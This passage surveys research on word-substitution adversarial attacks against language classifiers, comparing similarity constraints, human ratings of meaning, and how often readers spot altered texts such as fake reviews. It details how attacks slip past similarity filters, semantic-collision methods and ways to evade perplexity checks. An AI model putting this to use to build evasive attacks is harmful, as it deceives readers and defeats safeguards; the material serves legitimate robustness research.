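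Morris divides this area by the product of the two attacks' highest success rates to get the Adjusted Constraint C-Statistic (ACCS), a score between 0 and 1. In his illustration, the area is 0.105 and the highest success rates are 0.7 and 0.3, so the ACCS is 0.105 / (0.7 × 0.3) = 0.5. A naive constraint, which lets in all the second-order examples at the same threshold, scores 0, not the 0.5 that an ordinary classifier would score by guessing.

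He compared USE with BERTScore, which matches individual tokens in the two texts using vectors that depend on the surrounding words. Each range below covers three victim models, with 100 texts per dataset.

| Dataset | ACCS for USE | ACCS for BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.68–0.73 | 0.57–0.59 |
| SST-2 film reviews | 0.42–0.51 | 0.29–0.41 |
| Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.45 |

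USE scored higher than BERTScore in all nine comparisons, although in one it led by only 0.001. Morris concludes that USE is effective as a constraint and BERTScore nearly ineffective, but that contrast is too strong for the Rotten Tomatoes reviews, where the ranges overlap. He also acknowledges that neither model scored especially well on any task.

BERTScore had done better than USE in a preliminary test. Morris built a dataset from SNLI hypotheses by replacing between 10% and 50% of the words with synonyms or antonyms, then checked how well each model separated the two. BERTScore reached 0.71 and USE 0.64, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On PAWS, a collection of sentence pairs that share most of their words but often differ in meaning, the scores were 0.66 and 0.61. Morris suggests that BERTScore may be better at judging changes of one or two words and USE at judging larger ones.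 Since his second-order attack had to replace at least three words, the ACCS results provide little evidence about single substitutions.

### Are most successful attacks genuine?

Morris found first-order examples more than twice as often as second-order ones at any given threshold. He takes this as a sign that most adversarial examples in published attacks may be real errors by the victim model.

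The ratio is weak evidence for that conclusion because the two attacks were not equally difficult. The second-order attack needed three antonyms that GPT-2 scored as plausible, while the first-order attack could succeed with one synonym. Many words have no antonym in WordNet, so a short sentence may have too few words to replace, even if the similarity model would be easy to fool.

The count of first-order examples is probably too high as well. Morris counted every successful attack with WordNet synonyms as first-order, but Chiang and Lee found that about three-quarters of the PWWS attack's WordNet substitutions used a synonym for the wrong sense of the original word. Morris's GPT-2 check may have removed some substitutions like these, but it tests whether a word is probable, not whether the meaning is the same.

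Chiang and Lee also object that the words Morris replaced are not necessarily the ones a real attack would choose. The ratio compares how often each kind of example can be found, and doesn't give the share of published attacks in which the similarity model, rather than the victim, made the mistake.

### Unrelated texts that score as similar

Antonym swaps leave most of a sentence unchanged, so their high scores could come from the shared words. Song, Rush and Shmatikov (2020) showed in *Adversarial Semantic Collisions* that models can also give high similarity scores to texts with almost nothing in common. They call such texts semantic collisions and describe them as the inverse of adversarial examples.

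The attack requires full access to the similarity model and works as follows:

1. It represents each position in the new text by a weighted mixture of all the words in the vocabulary.
2. It adjusts the weights by following the gradient of the similarity score.
3. It turns the mixtures into real words from left to right, testing the most heavily weighted words at each position and keeping the combinations that score best.
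4. It uses the resulting text as the starting point for another round, until the score stops improving.

One target was the question "Does cannabis oil cure cancer? Or are the sellers hoaxing?" The attack produced "Pay off your mortgage der Seller chem Wad marijuana scarcity prince", which the model classified as a paraphrase with at least 99% confidence. Across a set of Quora questions, its confidence averaged 97%. In a search system, inserting collisions into irrelevant documents moved their median rank from 1,000 to about 10.

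A filter could reject such gibberish for its high perplexity, so Song and colleagues developed a version of the attack that also favors text to which a language model assigns high probability. In a test of choosing a reply in a conversation, the unrestricted collisions ranked first 99% of the time and the more natural ones 86% of the time.

Synonym attacks can't produce texts like these, because they replace one word at a time with nearby words. They also aren't designed to fool their own filter, but they test many candidates and keep those that pass the filter and damage the victim model's prediction. A candidate that changes the correct answer is especially likely to change the prediction, so the search tends to select candidates the filter should have rejected, even though it never uses the filter's gradient.

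### Training an encoder on labelled examples

Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022) argue in *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* that USE and BERT can place contradictory sentences close together because their training relies on context. USE learned partly by predicting a sentence from its surroundings, and BERT learned by predicting missing words. Ordinary word vectors place "east" near "west" for the same reason.

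Their alternative, the Semantics-Preserving-Encoder (SPE), averages the sentence vectors from seven small classifiers. Each classifier was trained on labelled data, such as positive and negative reviews, text labelled by emotion, or pairs of sentences that do or don't contradict each other. A sentiment classifier has to separate "This movie is so good" from "This movie is so bad" because they have opposite labels.

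| Change to "This movie is so good" | USE | SPE |
|---|---|---|
| good → bad | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| good → tasty | 0.89 | 0.95 |

USE ranks "bad", the opposite, slightly above "tasty", so no USE threshold could accept "tasty" and reject "bad". SPE correctly ranks "tasty" higher, although few people would describe a film that way.

Herel and colleagues ran TextFooler with each encoder and showed samples of the successful attacks to five people with native or near-native English. The raters judged on a four-point scale whether the original and altered texts had a similar meaning, ignoring typos and grammar. The table gives the overall success rate and the estimated rate after removing attacks that changed the meaning.

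| Texts attacked | USE, all successes | USE, meaning kept | SPE, all successes | SPE, meaning kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | 75.4% | 20.4% | 68.3% | 30.7% |
| Hate speech tweets | 69.1% | 27.0% | 65.6% | 45.9% |
| Rotten Tomatoes reviews | 96.4% | 41.5% | 89.0% | 61.4% |
| Yelp reviews | 90.5% | 7.2% | 87.4% | 36.7% |

On all four datasets, SPE produced more attacks that preserved the original meaning. But many attacks that changed the meaning still got through, including more than half of the successful ones on Yelp reviews and offensive tweets.

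The improvement on reviews may not carry over to other kinds of text. One of the seven classifiers was trained on Yelp reviews and another on SST-2, a set of film reviews, so SPE's training data included text much like two of the four test sets. The results on tweets are better evidence that SPE works more widely, since its training included neither of the tweet datasets.

The comparison also mixes the choice of encoder with the choice of threshold, because a stricter USE threshold would have removed more bad attacks. Herel and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating the experiment with the stricter version of TextFooler. On Rotten Tomatoes reviews, that attack succeeded 12.6% of the time with SPE, and 11.8% after the human check. The figures were 5.7% and 5.1% with BERTScore, and the success rate with USE was 0.3%. SPE therefore allowed more attacks without lowering their quality,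 which suggests that it was a better encoder and didn't just have a stricter threshold.

An encoder built from classifiers can only be expected to capture differences that affect their labels. Separating "Melbourne" from "Sydney", for example, does little to help a classifier predict sentiment. Herel and colleagues trained more than 40 classifiers and found that adding others to the best seven made the encoder worse. One classifier that separated formal English from slang placed synonyms and antonyms close together, because the difference between them was irrelevant to its task.

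SPE could also reject some genuine attacks, because a harmless synonym that misleads both the victim model and SPE's sentiment classifiers may lower the similarity score.

### Newer embedding models and language-model judges

Older similarity models are still in use. In *Semantic-Preserving Prompt Hijacking*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked large language models such as GPT-4 and required a BERTScore of at least 0.80 as a test of preserved meaning. Morris found that BERTScore generally gives lower scores than USE, and that 0.8 on USE may correspond to a BERTScore of about 0.5.

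Chiang and Lee tested encoders from 2022 or earlier, so their results don't show how the embedding models of 2025 and 2026 would perform. A better score on a general benchmark wouldn't show that a model works as a filter, since all-mpnet-base-v2 was the best in its package and still failed as one. Chiang and Lee recommend choosing encoders that respond to small changes in meaning and suggest DiffCSE, which other researchers had shown could distinguish sentences with tiny differences.

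Their experiment would be a suitable test for a newer model, starting with a single substitution. A useful encoder should score right-sense synonyms above antonyms and wrong-sense synonyms, with little overlap between the groups. Attacks that can insert or delete words need a separate test for negation. This matters less for TextFooler, because TextAttack's version leaves stop-words unchanged, including "no", "not" and "never".

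An attacker can also use a language-model judge, a large language model prompted to say whether two texts mean the same thing. It can read both texts together instead of reducing each one to a single vector before comparing them. A change from "men" to "women" could then decide the answer even in a long text, which would avoid the length effect.

Giving a model both texts as one input doesn't rule out second-order examples, however. Song and colleagues designed their collision attack for such models as well as for those that compare separate vectors. Their attack needs the model's gradients, which the user of a commercial judge wouldn't have, but a synonym attack can find mistakes without gradients by trying many candidates.

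Even a low error rate could let many bad words through. Suppose TextFooler considers 50 candidates for each of nine words, or 450 in all, and nine-tenths of them are unsuitable, as Chiang and Lee's counts suggest. A judge that wrongly accepted 2% of the unsuitable candidates would still let about eight through. The attack would then choose among the accepted words by how much they damaged the victim's prediction, which could favour the judge's mistakes over true synonyms.

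## Setting similarity thresholds by human judgement of meaning

TextFooler and GeneticAttack accept many substitutions that change the meaning. One remedy is to raise their similarity thresholds until people agree that the meaning is preserved. In 2020, Morris and colleagues had people rate the output of both attacks, then used further ratings to choose stricter thresholds. Under these thresholds, TextFooler's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

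The victim models were BERT and an LSTM, an older kind of neural network, so the success rates are out of date. The ratings are less so, because they depend on the altered texts rather than on which model was fooled.

### Asking about meaning instead of similarity

Earlier studies had also asked people to judge attacks, but often asked only how similar the original and altered texts were. Morris and colleagues objected that people may call two passages similar just because they share most of their words. "The film was good" and "The film was bad" are similar sentences with opposite meanings. A synonym attack leaves most of the text unchanged, so raters asked about similarity are likely to score it highly whatever the new words mean. Amazon Mechanical Turk, the online marketplace where the researchers hired their raters, offers a ready-made form for rating similarity, with a scale from "Not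 Similar At All" to "Highly Similar".

The researchers instead showed raters the two passages side by side, in random order, with the differing characters highlighted. Raters scored how far they agreed that "the changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). An attack passed if its average rating was at least 4 (agree).

The highlighting probably matters as well as the wording, since someone comparing two long reviews can easily miss a changed word. The paper does not test both questions on the same texts, so the size of the wording effect is unknown.

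### How people rated the two attacks

For each combination of attack and dataset, Morris and colleagues drew 100 successful examples and collected ten ratings of each. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. Both averages were well below 4, and GeneticAttack's was on the "disagree" side of the midpoint.

One of TextFooler's outputs shows what raters objected to. The original review said that Mick Jagger, Tom Stoppard and the director Michael Apted "deliver a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride". TextFooler changed what they deliver to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

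GeneticAttack's lower rating is surprising, because its word-level limit is stricter than TextFooler's. Morris and colleagues suspect that TextFooler benefited from its sentence check, which GeneticAttack lacks. Another possible reason is that the original GeneticAttack could replace the same word repeatedly, letting the meaning drift. The comparison can't show which explanation is right, because GeneticAttack targeted an LSTM and TextFooler targeted BERT.

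On average, only about five of the ten raters chose the most common answer for a given pair of texts. The rating of any single example is therefore not very reliable, though an average over hundreds of examples is still informative.

### From ratings to thresholds

To set the word threshold, Morris and colleagues showed people pairs of words outside any sentence and asked whether replacing the first word with the second would generally preserve a sentence's meaning. They grouped the pairs by cosine similarity, in steps of 0.02, and looked at how the average answer changed. They chose a minimum of 0.9, far above TextFooler's 0.5.

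To set the sentence threshold, they kept the word threshold at 0.9 and ran the attack with sentence thresholds of 0.95, 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99. They again collected ten ratings for each of 100 examples per setting. At 0.98, raters agreed on average that the changes preserved the meaning.

The word-pair question was easy to misread. When Hauser and colleagues used almost the same wording a year later, many workers in a first trial agreed that "bad" could replace "good", apparently because they judged whether both words fit the same sentence rather than whether they meant the same thing. The researchers added a note explaining the difference, planted test pairs such as "sofa" and "couch", and rejected workers who got these wrong. Morris and colleagues had hired only workers with strong records but had planted no test pairs, though they said they would in future. Some of the answers behind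 the 0.9 threshold may therefore reflect the same misreading.

### The adjusted attack

TFAdjusted uses the same search as TextFooler but applies the two new thresholds and adds a grammar checker, LanguageTool, which rejects any change that adds an error it can detect. Morris and colleagues ran both attacks against BERT on film reviews (IMDB), business reviews (Yelp), single sentences from Rotten Tomatoes film reviews (MR), and two datasets about whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI and MNLI).

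| | IMDB | Yelp | MR | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning rating, TextFooler | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 | – | – |
| Meaning rating, TFAdjusted | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 | – | – |
| Success rate, TextFooler | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| Success rate, TFAdjusted | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% | 14.8% |

The ratings now reached the minimum of 4 on two datasets and narrowly missed it on Yelp. The success rate fell by at least 71 percentage points on every dataset.

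The ratings improved partly because the substitutes were closer to the original words and partly because fewer words were changed. On MR, where a sentence has about 20 words, the share of words changed fell from 18.9% to 11.1%, or from roughly four words to two. An attack with few candidate substitutes succeeds mostly on texts where one or two substitutions are enough, and raters have less to object to in those texts.

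The paper prints ten randomly chosen MR attacks. TextFooler succeeded on nine of them. It turned "beautifully articulated portrayals" into "terribly jointed portrayals" and "hardly memorable" into "just memorable", changes that a sentiment classifier ought to respond to. TFAdjusted succeeded on one, changing a film's "clever bits" to "clever traits", where TextFooler had used "clever smithereens".

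Morris and colleagues also tested suspiciousness, with a question like the one that Dyrmishi and colleagues later put to 378 people. Raters saw original and altered MR sentences, one at a time, and said whether each was real or computer-altered. With TextFooler's sentences, they identified 57% of the altered ones and wrongly suspected 19% of the originals. Half of the sentences were altered, so guessing would give 50% accuracy, and the raters reached 69.2%. With TFAdjusted's sentences, their accuracy fell to 58.8%, which cut their advantage over guessing by more than half, from 19.2 points to 8.8.

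The researchers then added each attack's output to BERT's training data. TextFooler produced 7,382 adversarial examples from 9,595 MR sentences, and TFAdjusted produced 825. Training on TextFooler's examples slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary test sentences, while training on TFAdjusted's slightly raised it. This could be because many of TextFooler's examples no longer matched their labels, or because there were far more of them. Neither set made the model noticeably harder to attack.

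### Which limit did the restricting

Morris and colleagues removed TFAdjusted's constraints one at a time and measured the success rate again. (For MNLI, the paper gives a starting point of 14.3% here and 14.8% in its main results.)

| Constraint removed | IMDB | Yelp | MR | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% | 14.3% |
| Grammar checker | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% | 9.0% | 15.4% |
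| Sentence similarity | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% | 31.2% | 44.4% |
| Word similarity | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% | 69.8% | 82.7% |

The limit on word similarity restricted the attack most. Without it, the attack succeeded on more than half of the inputs in every dataset, even though the altered texts still had to reach a sentence similarity of 0.98. A single substitution changes a sentence embedding so little that even this threshold allows many substitutions. The success rate rose most on IMDB, which has long reviews, and least on MR, which has short sentences. That fits the tendency of longer texts to hide substitutions, though the datasets also differ in other ways.

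Removing the grammar checker hardly changed anything. Either the attack seldom tried ungrammatical words, or LanguageTool seldom caught them.

### Inflected forms pass both checks

The first example in Morris and colleagues' paper is a TFAdjusted attack on the review "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd". Changing "film" to "films" switched BERT's prediction from negative to positive. The new prediction is plainly wrong because the review's meaning is nearly intact, even though "films" is not a synonym of "film".

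Chiang and Lee noticed that many of TFAdjusted's substitutions are like this, which is the expected effect of a high cosine threshold. They sorted the attack's substitutions on AG-News, with BERT as the victim, and the difference from TextFooler is large:

| Type of substitution | TextFooler | TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Matched-sense synonyms | 0.8% | 4.3% |
| Synonyms in another sense | 3.3% | 9.6% |
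| Inflected or derived forms | 5.0% | 43.2% |
| Others | 90.9% | 42.9% |

The stricter thresholds raised the share of matched-sense synonyms about fivefold, though from near zero, and the share of inflected and derived forms almost ninefold.

Some of these forms are harmless. TFAdjusted changed "export tax subsidies" to "export taxation subsidies", which is clumsy but clear. Others are errors that the grammar checker should have rejected, such as "Chavez Recall Voted" for "Chavez Recall Vote". LanguageTool misses many such errors. In Chiang and Lee's test with deliberately wrong verb forms, it reported only 0.97 errors for every 4.37 wrong verbs.

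Morris and colleagues report that TFAdjusted introduced grammatical errors in 0% of its examples. That figure follows from the design, since the attack discards every text in which LanguageTool detects a new error. It covers only errors the checker detects, and the researchers warn that MR's lowercase, pre-processed text is hard for the checker to parse.

### What survives of the 2020 result

The criticism concerns TFAdjusted, so it does not affect the low ratings of the original attacks. Chiang and Lee's counts help explain those ratings. If nine-tenths of TextFooler's substitutions are neither synonyms nor forms of the original word, raters have good reason to doubt that the meaning is the same.

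The finding that the success rate fell also holds, because a better grammar checker would have rejected more of TFAdjusted's examples and lowered the rate further.

The claim that TFAdjusted's examples are grammatical does not hold. The higher meaning ratings are probably genuine, but they are weaker evidence of better synonyms than they appear to be. "Vote" and "voted" are close in meaning, so a rater asked only about meaning has little reason to mark the substitution down. People also did not rate AG-News examples, and the reviews they did rate may have contained a different mix of substitutions.

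One objection is that the thresholds of 0.9 and 0.98 are too strict. Hauser and colleagues point out that both were chosen as the level at which people agree on average, so they exclude every substitution that people accepted at a lower score. Berger and colleagues' figures imply that nearly three-quarters of words in the counter-fitted space have no neighbour above 0.9, though most words surely have some acceptable substitute. TFAdjusted's success rate of 5% to 15% therefore doesn't measure how often a good synonym could fool BERT, and the true rate could well be higher.

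### Ratings of single substitutions

Hauser and colleagues asked people about individual substitutions from four attacks instead of whole texts. For each attack, ten people rated each of 100 word pairs, and five people rated each of another 100 substitutions shown with a little of the surrounding text and the changed word highlighted. The scale ran from 1 (strongly disagree that the meaning is preserved) to 7 (strongly agree), with 4 as neutral.

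| Attack | Average, words alone | Average, in context | Rated above 5 in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 1.64 | 1.85 | 3% |

No attack reached the neutral point under either condition. PWWS scored about as well as TextFooler when people saw only the words, but its score fell by more than a point when they saw the text, as one would expect from an attack that takes words from WordNet without checking their sense.

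BAE had the strictest sentence threshold of the four attacks and the lowest ratings. Since BAE has no word-level limit, this result agrees with the TFAdjusted ablation that a high sentence score does little to keep out bad word substitutions.

Hauser and colleagues used the ratings in context to make a rough estimate that only 1% to 4% of successful attacks preserve the meaning throughout.

### Whether BERT was robust after all

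The title of Hauser and colleagues' paper announces that BERT is robust. Apart from the ratings, they offer two kinds of evidence. The first comes from tightening TextFooler's thresholds in stages, always comparing the altered text with the original:

| Minimum word similarity | Minimum sentence similarity | Success on AG-News | Success on Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | 88.8% | 91.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.878 | 25.0% | 49.2% |
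| 0.7 | 0.85 | 22.5% | 42.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | 11.6% | 25.2% |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 7.5% | 11.1% |

These limits are looser than TFAdjusted's, and most of the attack's success disappears anyway.

The other evidence is a two-step defence. During training, the researchers replaced up to 40% of the words, starting with the most important, with random neighbours from the counter-fitted space. At prediction time, they altered eight copies of each text in the same way and added up the model's outputs. On AG-News, the training step lowered TextFooler's success rate from 85.0% to 52.4%, and both steps together lowered it to 3.9%. Accuracy on unaltered texts fell by less than a percentage point. If random substitutions undo most attacks, the attacks probably depend on a few unusual words and not on a deep weakness in how the model processes a sentence.

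However, the researchers did not test the second step fairly, because they applied it only to attacks that had already finished. An attacker who searched against the whole system, including its random copies, might find texts that defeat it. Hauser and colleagues leave this open but expect the search to remain difficult.

Whether BERT is "robust" to these attacks depends on what counts as a mistake. The attacks are supposed to preserve meaning, and the ratings are strong evidence that they usually don't. But a classifier only has to give the right label, and in the 2021 experiment by Mozes and colleagues, nearly all the film reviews that TextFooler altered to fool the classifier kept their sentiment, so the classifier labelled them wrongly. The ratings are therefore stronger evidence against the claim that these attacks are imperceptible than for the claim that BERT is robust.

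### How many examples to discard

Herel and colleagues put the problem as a discard rate: up to 70% of the examples from existing attacks, they write, should be thrown away because the meaning has changed. Their own results for TextFooler with USE give a wider range. Dividing the success rate after the human check by the rate before it leaves these shares to discard:

| Texts attacked | Share of successes to discard |
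|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes reviews | 57% |
| Hate speech tweets | 61% |
| Offensive tweets | 73% |
| Yelp reviews | 92% |

The average is 71%, so the published figure describes a typical dataset better than it describes the worst one. Each share comes from a sample of 100 examples and could easily be off by several percentage points. Yelp reviews are much longer than the other texts, so an attack can go wrong in more places.

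Most examples failed even though these raters applied an easier test than those of Morris and colleagues. They judged only whether the meaning was similar, and an average of 2.5 out of 4, the midpoint of the scale, was enough to pass. TextFooler's average of 3.28 out of 5 on the earlier scale would also have passed a midpoint threshold.

Herel and colleagues also give some independent support to the strict thresholds. When TFAdjusted used their encoder, SPE, it succeeded on 10.8% of hate speech tweets before the human check and 9.8% after. On Yelp, though, the rate fell from 8.2% to 4.5%, so nearly half of the successful attacks had still changed the meaning.

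### Why success rates need matching thresholds

Jin and colleagues reported that TextFooler succeeded more often than GeneticAttack. To test whether this was due to a better search method, Morris and colleagues ran both search methods on MR with the same constraints.

| Constraints | TextFooler's search | GeneticAttack's search |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | 91.1% | 95.0% |
| TFAdjusted's | 10.6% | 12.0% |

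GeneticAttack's search was slightly better in both cases, though it needed over 40 times as many queries to the victim model. TextFooler's reported advantage came from its looser constraints. Switching the search method changed the success rate by at most four points, while switching the constraints changed it by more than 80.

The similarity threshold determines which changes are allowed, so attacks with different thresholds are attempting tasks of different difficulty. If one attack succeeds 90% of the time at a minimum similarity of 0.5 and another succeeds 60% of the time at 0.8, we can't tell from these rates which attack has the better search or which victim model is more vulnerable.

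The same similarity threshold may be stricter or looser with a different encoder. Morris and colleagues chose 0.98 for a version of BERT trained to judge sentence similarity, but Chiang and Lee list TFAdjusted with USE at 0.98. When Herel and colleagues ran TFAdjusted with USE, it succeeded on 0.3% of Rotten Tomatoes reviews, compared with the 10.6% that Morris and colleagues report for the same collection. The encoder may be only part of the reason, because the victim models were also different (RoBERTa and BERT).

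### Checks on newer attacks and models

Recent work has mostly looked for a better automatic test instead of asking people again where to set a cosine threshold. *Confidence Elicitation* (2025), an attack on large language models, still takes its substitutes from the counter-fitted space and describes each as a "previously vetted synonym", which Chiang and Lee's counts contradict. In *From Insight to Exploit*, a language model rates the similarity of the original and altered texts from 1 to 10. The researchers chose the minimum score to balance attack success against similarity, and did not base it on people's judgements of meaning.

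In studies that used human judges, the results varied widely. For *PromptRobust* (2023), five volunteers compared 100 altered prompts for language models with the originals and found at least 85% acceptable for each kind of attack they checked. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025), evaluators judged examples from an attack that had done well on automatic measures, and found that 7% preserved the meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. The paper attributes this to word deletions and to substitutes from a masked language model, which can include antonyms. Nearly all of the judged examples targeted a version of RoBERTa trained to resist attacks, which may have forced more drastic changes. The two studies also differ in almost everything else, so the gap between their results is weak evidence about whether attacks have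 improved.

Several studies from 2026 replace or supplement cosine similarity with mutual entailment, which requires each text to follow from the other. "Two men are sitting down" and "Two women are standing down" would fail this test, although their USE similarity score was 0.93. One of these studies, *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026), justifies the choice by citing Morris and colleagues as finding that 38% of altered texts change the meaning, but that figure is the share with new grammatical errors.

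*D-Judge* (2026) provides better evidence. It describes a defence that rewrites a language model's answers to disrupt attempts to bypass its safety training. People compared 100 rewritten answers with the originals and judged whether both gave the same amount of usable information. The entailment test matched their judgements better than an embedding-similarity test did, and people accepted 90% of the rewrites that it accepted. This figure may not carry over to attacks that substitute words to cause errors, because it comes from rewritten answers.

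The closest recent counterpart to the TFAdjusted experiment is *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026). It uses GCG, a gradient-guided token search related to HotFlip, to change a question until a language model gives an answer that conflicts with the text it was given. Cosine similarity only guides the search, and a result counts only if it then passes a mutual-entailment test. With a minimum cosine of 0.75, the attack's success rate was 100% before the entailment test and 6.7% after it. Success before the test stayed close to 100% for thresholds up to 0.95.

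The drop resembles the one from TextFooler to TFAdjusted, but here an entailment model made the final judgement, and such models make mistakes too. The original TextFooler fooled BERT on about 95% of examples from the entailment tasks SNLI and MNLI, even if many of its changes altered the meaning. Applying the entailment test only after the search gives some protection, because the attack can't use the test's results to choose its words.

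## Whether readers notice the substitutions

An entailment test or a rating of meaning compares an altered text with the original, but someone reading a fake review or a phishing email sees only the altered text, so they can notice odd wording but not a change in meaning. Two surveys measured how well people can tell altered texts from real ones, and their results conflict.

### A survey of nine attacks

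Dyrmishi and colleagues surveyed 378 adults, 200 from the paid platform Prolific and the rest from university networks, LinkedIn and similar channels. Among the participants, 136 were native or bilingual English speakers, 183 had professional proficiency and 59 had limited proficiency.

The researchers ran nine word-substitution attacks from TextAttack against classifiers for film reviews (IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes) and business reviews (Yelp). From 25,283 successful attacks they selected 3,168 altered texts of at most 50 words. The questionnaire explained that a program had replaced some words in some of the texts, but gave no hint about which words it would choose. It had three parts:

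1. Participants saw ten texts one at a time, five altered and five original. They judged each text's sentiment, grammar and clarity, and said whether a human had written it or a computer had altered it. If they chose the computer, they marked the words they thought were new.
2. They saw four more altered texts, learned how many words had changed in each, and had to pick exactly that many.
3. They saw the same four texts beside the originals and judged whether the meaning had survived.

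| Measure | Altered texts | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| People gave the correct label | 71.86% | 88.78% for original texts |
| People called the text computer-altered | 60.33% | 21.43% for original texts |
| Altered words found, number unknown | 45.28% | Depends on how many words people marked |
| Altered words found, number given | 52.38% | At most about 25% for random picks |

According to the paper's summary, participants would put 28.14% of the altered texts in a different class from the original. But they disagreed with the dataset's label for 11.22% of the unaltered texts. The attacks therefore account for about 17 percentage points, which is still large.

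Participants caught 60.33% of the altered texts and correctly accepted 78.57% of the originals. Their balanced accuracy, the average of these two rates, was about 69.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. Morris and colleagues found almost the same accuracy, 69.2%, for TextFooler's film-review sentences, and 58.8% for TFAdjusted's.

Even with an accuracy of 69.5%, ordinary readers would be wrong about most of the reviews they suspect, because most reviews are genuine. Suppose that 1 review in 100 is altered and that readers suspect texts at the rates in the survey. Out of 10,000 reviews, they would suspect about 60 of the 100 altered ones and 2,122 of the 9,900 genuine ones, so fewer than 3% of their suspicions would be correct.

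### How many altered words people found

The 45.28% figure covers only texts that participants had already called computer-altered. If we count every altered word in the other texts as missed, participants found about 27% of the altered words without being prompted (0.6033 × 45.28%). They could also mark as many words as they liked, so someone who marked half the text would find about half of the altered words by chance.

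The second test has a clearer baseline. If 20% of the words in a text are new, someone who picks that many words at random will find 20% of the new ones on average. The counts in the paper's appendix imply that about 22% to 25% of the words in these texts were new, so participants did roughly twice as well as chance.

That comparison may still overstate how well participants noticed the substitutions, because attacks seldom replace words such as "the" and "of". If half of a review is such words, a participant who picked at random from the other half would find 45% to 50% of the altered words without noticing anything odd. The 52.38% is therefore good evidence that people can narrow down where the changes are, but weaker evidence that the new words stand out.

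The survey also used more heavily altered texts than the attacks usually produce. Dyrmishi and colleagues sampled texts across different amounts of change, up to 40% of the words. In the first part of the survey, TextFooler's texts had about 27% to 30% of their words altered, compared with the 18.9% that Morris and colleagues measured on Rotten Tomatoes sentences. People were more suspicious of texts with more altered words, so the survey probably overstates how suspicious typical output looks. The amount of change had no clear effect on whether people labeled the texts correctly.

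### Embedding neighbours protect the label, not the disguise

Four of the nine attacks replace words with their neighbours in an embedding space and limit how far the text may move in that space. They are TextFooler, Kuleshov (named after its author), and two 2019 versions of GeneticAttack, FGA and IGA. Three others use a masked language model to find substitutes. The table groups the attacks by where they get their substitutes and gives the average rating for meaning preservation, on a scale from 1 to 4.

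| Attack | Source of words | Correct label | Suspected | Meaning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGA | Embedding neighbours | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| IGA | Embedding neighbours | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.58 |
| Kuleshov | Embedding neighbours | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | Embedding neighbours | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| PWWS | WordNet | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| PSO | HowNet | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
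| BERT-Attack | Masked language model | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| BAE | Masked language model | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | Masked language model | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.70 |

Only for the four embedding attacks did people label the altered texts about as accurately as the originals. They labelled 86% of these texts correctly on average, compared with 61% for the attacks that use masked language models. The 55.4% for BAE and CLARE is not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two labels. But people suspected that texts had been altered about equally often for both kinds of attack, on average 58% of the time for embedding attacks and 57% for masked language models.

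Counter-fitting probably explains much of the difference in labels, because it excludes many of the antonyms that a masked language model would allow. In a sentiment task, antonyms are the substitutes most likely to reverse the label. The benefit may be smaller when the label doesn't depend on positive and negative words, as when the task is to identify which city a news item is about.

These attacks differ in more than the source of their words. FGA and IGA may change at most 20% of a text, so their results leave out the heavily altered texts that people suspect most. BAE and CLARE have sentence-similarity thresholds that some of the others lack, and the attacks search in different ways. Each attack received only about 90 to 230 judgements in the first part, so a gap of a few points between two attacks could be chance, but the gap in labels between the groups is too large to be chance.

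Someone posting a fake review needs readers to understand the intended message without becoming suspicious. The paper doesn't report how often both happen, but if the two judgements are independent, about 33% of TextFooler's texts would keep their label and avoid suspicion, compared with 27% of BAE's, 45% of FGA's and 70% of the originals. TextFooler's large advantage over BAE in keeping the label therefore mostly disappears when the text also has to look natural.

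### Clarity and grammar

How clear a text seemed was closely related to whether people suspected it. Participants rated clarity from 1 (not clear) to 4 (very clear):

| Clarity rating | Share of altered texts called computer-altered |
|---|---|
| 1 | 86.8% |
| 2 | 75.7% |
| 3 | 56.7% |
| 4 | 25.5% |

Readers suspected the clearest altered texts only slightly more often than the originals (21.43%). The same person judged both how clear each text was and whether it was suspicious, so the link between the two answers doesn't prove that confusion causes suspicion. Someone who has decided that a text looks wrong may also mark it down for clarity.

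Dyrmishi and colleagues report that people were less likely to suspect a text in which they saw grammar errors (44.6%) than one in which they saw none (73.0%). They conclude that perceived grammar errors do not explain suspicion.

This may be a mix-up in how the answers were recorded. The questionnaire asked "Does the text respect grammar rules?", so "yes" meant that the grammar was fine. If the analysis counted "yes" as "errors exist", the result is backwards, and people suspected ungrammatical texts more often, as one would expect. The same mistake would also explain why CLARE and BERT-Attack swap places between two tests. When people saw only the altered texts, CLARE appears to have the most errors (53.8%) and BERT-Attack the fewest (23.7%). When they also saw the originals, CLARE has the fewest added errors (16.4%) and BERT-Attack the most (55.4%). The published tables can't confirm the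 mistake, but they give good reason to doubt that grammar is irrelevant.

Native speakers were not much more suspicious than other readers. Native speakers suspected 57.0% of the altered texts, people with professional proficiency 64.6%, and people with limited proficiency 54.8%.

### A survey in which people noticed much less

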